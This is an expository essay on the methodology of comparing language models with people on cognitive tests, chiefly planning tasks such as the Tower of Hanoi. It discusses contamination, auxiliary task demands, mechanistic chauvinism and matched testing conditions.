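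A model's success on a planning test may still reflect planning even if the model has seen similar problems, since people also practise, and experienced chess players can plan. But a player who recites a memorised opening is not planning those moves. The evidence of planning comes when the opponent departs from the memorised moves. Researchers can look for the same kind of evidence in a model if they know what was in its training data. They usually don't know this for closed models, which Ivanova sees as a reason for basic research to prioritise open ones.

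### Failing for an unrelated reason

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. Their staring reveals this knowledge because looking requires less motor control than holding.

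Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, readily explaining a success as a trick but treating a failure as proof that the ability is missing. They call this auxiliary oversight and describe three kinds of factor that can cause a capable model to fail.

Some failures come from auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. Others come from too little computation, as when a student cannot solve a problem mentally but can with pen and paper. One experimental network repeats its internal calculations a variable number of times before answering. Given a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars, it wrongly chose "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly chose "glow sticks" after more. The third kind of failure comes from interference between mechanisms.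 In studies of small networks trained on clock arithmetic, a network could form a general method and still get new problems wrong, because memorised answers interfered until later training removed them.

Interference might explain why GPT-4 kept giving the textbook solution to Vazquez's altered tower puzzle, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4's answers broke the puzzle's rules after a hint stopped it from giving that solution.

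### Hu and Frank's experiment

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra demands reduce performance more in weaker models, as they do in younger children. They distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem more difficult, whereas turning it into a story about apples adds a demand, because the solver also has to interpret the story.

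The study tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a more and a less demanding version of each task.

| Ability | More demanding form | Less demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between grids of digits | write the missing digits | compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Overriding an intuitive answer | write the answer | compare the probabilities of the correct and the intuitive answer |
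| Predicting the last word of a passage | answer a question about which word comes next | measure the probability of the word directly |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | say which of two sentences is better | compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the demand gap as

gap = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*)),

where *p* is accuracy on the less demanding form and *q* is accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of about 1.0, and one that scores 50% and 10% has a gap of about 2.2.

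The gap was smaller in larger models for all four abilities, although it hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. This trend was statistically significant for analogies (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (*p* = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both, the model performed well on the less demanding form earlier than on the more demanding one.

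The evidence is strongest for word prediction. The less demanding form of the analogies and trick questions supplied answers to choose from, while the more demanding form required the model to write its own. A model with no relevant ability could score 50% by guessing between two answers and near zero when writing one, which would look like a large demand gap. Guessing cannot produce the gap in word prediction, where both forms measure the probability of the same word, or in grammar, where both forms are choices between two sentences.

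The result was not significant for the task closest to inhibition. In one of its questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people think of $3 first. The larger models strongly favored the intuitive answers even when the test only compared the probabilities they assigned to each answer, so having to write the answer did not cause their errors.

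All 13 models tested were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore does not show how large the gap is in a current reasoning model. If the gap keeps shrinking as models improve, incidental demands become a weaker explanation for the strongest models' failures.

Critics can object that a defender may blame every failure on some hidden demand. The best reply is to remove the suspected demand and test again. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which Firestone takes as good evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. In the n-back studies, shortening the sequences to four letters was a similar test, because a model that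 still compared the wrong letters could hardly have run out of memory.

### Reaching the answer by another method

A model may solve a task in a way that no person would. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general. They compare two models that add numbers correctly. One looks up each answer in a large table of memorised sums and fails on any sum not in the table. The other has learned a general procedure that differs from the one people use. They would say that only the second can add, and they do not think it matters that its procedure is not human.

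This position is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) mentions a long-standing objection from the philosopher Ned Block, that a machine could respond just as a person would without thinking. Millière and Rathkopf's lookup table is a partial answer, since it would fail on new problems. But a large enough table would fail on very few, so they also recommend examining a model's internal mechanisms.

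Ying and colleagues use a framework by the neuroscientist David Marr that helps identify what the disagreement is about. Two systems can be compared by the problem they solve, the steps and representations they use, or their physical make-up. For example, one person may solve the Tower of Hanoi by building a stack of goals, and another by moving the smallest disc round the pegs. They solve the same problem with similar brains but use different steps.

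Whether a model is planning depends on how it reaches a solution, because planning requires working out where each action would lead. It is therefore fair to ask whether a model does this, as long as people are held to the same standard. A person who solves the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disc in rotation is not planning either. It would be chauvinism, however, to require the model to search as people do, for example by looking only a few moves ahead.

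Research on vision gives a reason not to assume that a task requires the mechanism humans use, since other mechanisms may also be enough. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined earlier suggestions that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. They concluded that feedback might not be necessary.

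### Abilities defined by human limits

Some human abilities, such as working memory, make sense only because people have certain limits. A person shows working memory by coping with limited storage. When the whole list of letters stays in a model's context window, a perfect score is no more evidence of a large working memory than it would be for a person reading from a printed list.

Lin's treatment of conscientiousness suggests a way to handle such cases. In people, the word implies an effort of self-discipline, which Lin says a language model's behaviour cannot show. A researcher can still measure how well the model organises its answers and follows instructions, but should name the score after that behaviour. Lin would reserve the human term for measurements shown to be equivalent in people and models. By that rule, researchers would describe a model's n-back score as its accuracy at finding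 an earlier item in a text.

Another response is to impose human limits on the machine. Firestone describes a study of adversarial images, pictures with tiny changes, usually invisible to people, that make a vision program mistake a cat for a dog. When the researchers put a simulated human retina in front of the program, only changes that remained after the retina's processing could fool it, and people who saw the resulting images briefly also tended to see a dog. Part of what had looked like a difference in thinking therefore came from the eye. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues took the same approach when they gave language models a four-slot memory, but this did not make the models' errors human-like.

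This objection applies less to planning, which is not defined in terms of limited memory. Even a planner with unlimited paper has to compare alternatives. Models also have their own limits. Without a chain of thought, a transformer has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that this is too little to solve many step-by-step problems. A test that strained this limit might reveal more about how a model uses its resources than a test designed to overload a person.

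### Instructions, practice and motivation

Even a suitable task gives a misleading comparison if people get more help than models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Lampinen noticed that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

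Ivanova's default is to test people and models under the same conditions, and to report and justify every difference. Firestone thinks identical conditions are sometimes the wrong aim. For example, a psychologist studying how different species learn from rewards would not pay rats in dollars. In one vision study, people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture collapsed suddenly once the patch shrank below a critical size, while a program's accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and when others chose patches to suit the program, its accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

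The two views are compatible if researchers give people and models the same information about the task but adapt how they present it. In card sorting, for example, they would tell both that the rule can change, or tell neither.

Motivation is harder to equalise. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still fail the standard test because it does not care about the mark on its face. A person may get bored during a long session, but *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm does not tire over many trials. A language model has no obvious counterpart to boredom, but its training may bias it towards short answers. If it abbreviates a list of moves as a result, its score suffers much as a person's does when they stop trying.

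Researchers also tend to overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Ying and colleagues collected answers from 117 people on nine benchmarks, mostly of social and moral judgement, and found that people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. The official answers to such subjective questions may be wrong, but a program can verify the answer to a planning task, so human errors there are clear. About a fifth of the people who tried Blocks World failed, so it is unreasonable to require perfection before calling a model's planning humanlike.

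### Rules for better tests

Ivanova's 14 recommendations mostly keep the human tests but make their use more rigorous. Besides new items and matched conditions, she asks for control conditions that a model using a shortcut would also pass, such as the Winograd sentences with the nouns removed. She advises giving people the exact wording given to the model. She also recommends using many tests of the same ability, since a model is less likely to exploit a different loophole in each of 20 reasoning tasks than to exploit one in a single task. According to Ying and colleagues, Frank's *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) recommends evaluating models carefully and incrementally with the methods of developmental psychology. For planning, this could mean starting with a choice between two moves and adding one requirement at a time until the model fails.

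Lin's workflow has six stages: define the goal, validate the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and claim only what they support. The evidence required depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers needs to show only that it sorts them accurately. One who describes a stable tendency in the model needs reliable scores across repeated runs and reworded prompts. One who claims that the model works as the human mind does needs experiments on its internal mechanisms as well. Lin also requires evidence of measurement invariance before comparing the average scores of people and models. Few of the planning and card-sorting studies could meet that standard, though they can still report how many problems a model solved.

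Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on models and develop new ones based on how models actually differ. They object to tests that a false theory could easily pass. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, average human scores are close to the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle, because half the questions are reversed and answers to pairs such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" cancel out. Finding that its personality is "human-like" therefore proves almost nothing. A model is much less likely to pass a test of shortest plans by accident.

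Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also list reliance on benchmarks made for people as one of five human-centred assumptions that may hold research back. *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes borrowing the methods of psychological testing but not the tests themselves, and measuring how well a system acquires new skills instead of what it already knows.

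Sühr and colleagues admit that they have not solved some of the problems with building tests from scratch. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, but nobody has settled whether a language model is more like one person or a whole population, or what a representative sample of models would be. Developers might also replace the models before researchers finish calibrating a test on them. Millière and Rathkopf suggest a more practical way to start, which is to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, then revise the list as researchers learn how models work. Sühr and colleagues accept that some traits of models may overlap with human ones and that human tests can offer insight into what models can do, so the two positions are closer than their call to stop using human tests suggests.

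### A wrong list and a correct program

Suppose a model lists the moves for an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi and makes an illegal move about 50 moves in. When it is asked for a program instead, it writes one that prints all 255 moves correctly. Researchers reported both kinds of result for reasoning models in 2025. The table shows what people who hold each position would conclude.

| Position | From the wrong list | From the correct program |
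|---|---|---|
| A score shows the ability | the model cannot plan | the model can plan |
| Contamination explains passes | no objection to counting the failure | the model may have recalled a textbook program |
| Unrelated demands explain failures | writing 255 moves may have hidden an ability to plan | the model knows a correct method |
| Other methods count | a move-by-move answer is only one way to solve the puzzle | the model has a general solution, if it can adapt it |
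| The ability presupposes human limits | the error is not a sign of a small working memory | the computer has taken over the load that makes the puzzle hard for people |
| Conditions must be equal | people should also write 255 moves without seeing the pegs | people should also be allowed to write a program |
| Models need their own tests | a measure of how many dependent steps the model can carry out | a separate measure of programming |

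Taking both scores at face value leads to a contradiction, so at least one of the two inferences must be rejected. Whether the length of the list of moves is an unrelated demand depends on the ability being tested. Extra discs add moves but no new kind of decision, so length is unrelated to planning. If the test is meant to measure how accurately a model carries out a procedure, length is what makes the task difficult, and the failure should count fully against the model.

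Su, Marques and colleagues removed the demand for a long answer by having standard models move one disc at a time, and found that the models fell into loops. This counts against the idea that length alone was hiding an ability to plan, but they did not run the test on reasoning models.

The defence of other methods can also be tested by changing the rules, for example by allowing the smallest disc to support the middle one. A general solution should still work after such a change. A model that still printed the textbook program would show only that it could recall a procedure, even though that procedure works for any number of discs. A model that worked out a new program for the new rules would provide much stronger evidence of planning.

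Under Lin's workflow, the two results support the claim that the model can write a working program for this puzzle but makes errors when it lists the moves itself. They do not support a claim that it plans, or fails to plan, as people do. A short problem that asks for the moves from one random arrangement of four discs to another would be better evidence for either claim, and people could attempt it under the same conditions. A correct answer would still not show whether the model had compared the possible moves. Researchers would have to study its internal mechanisms to find out.
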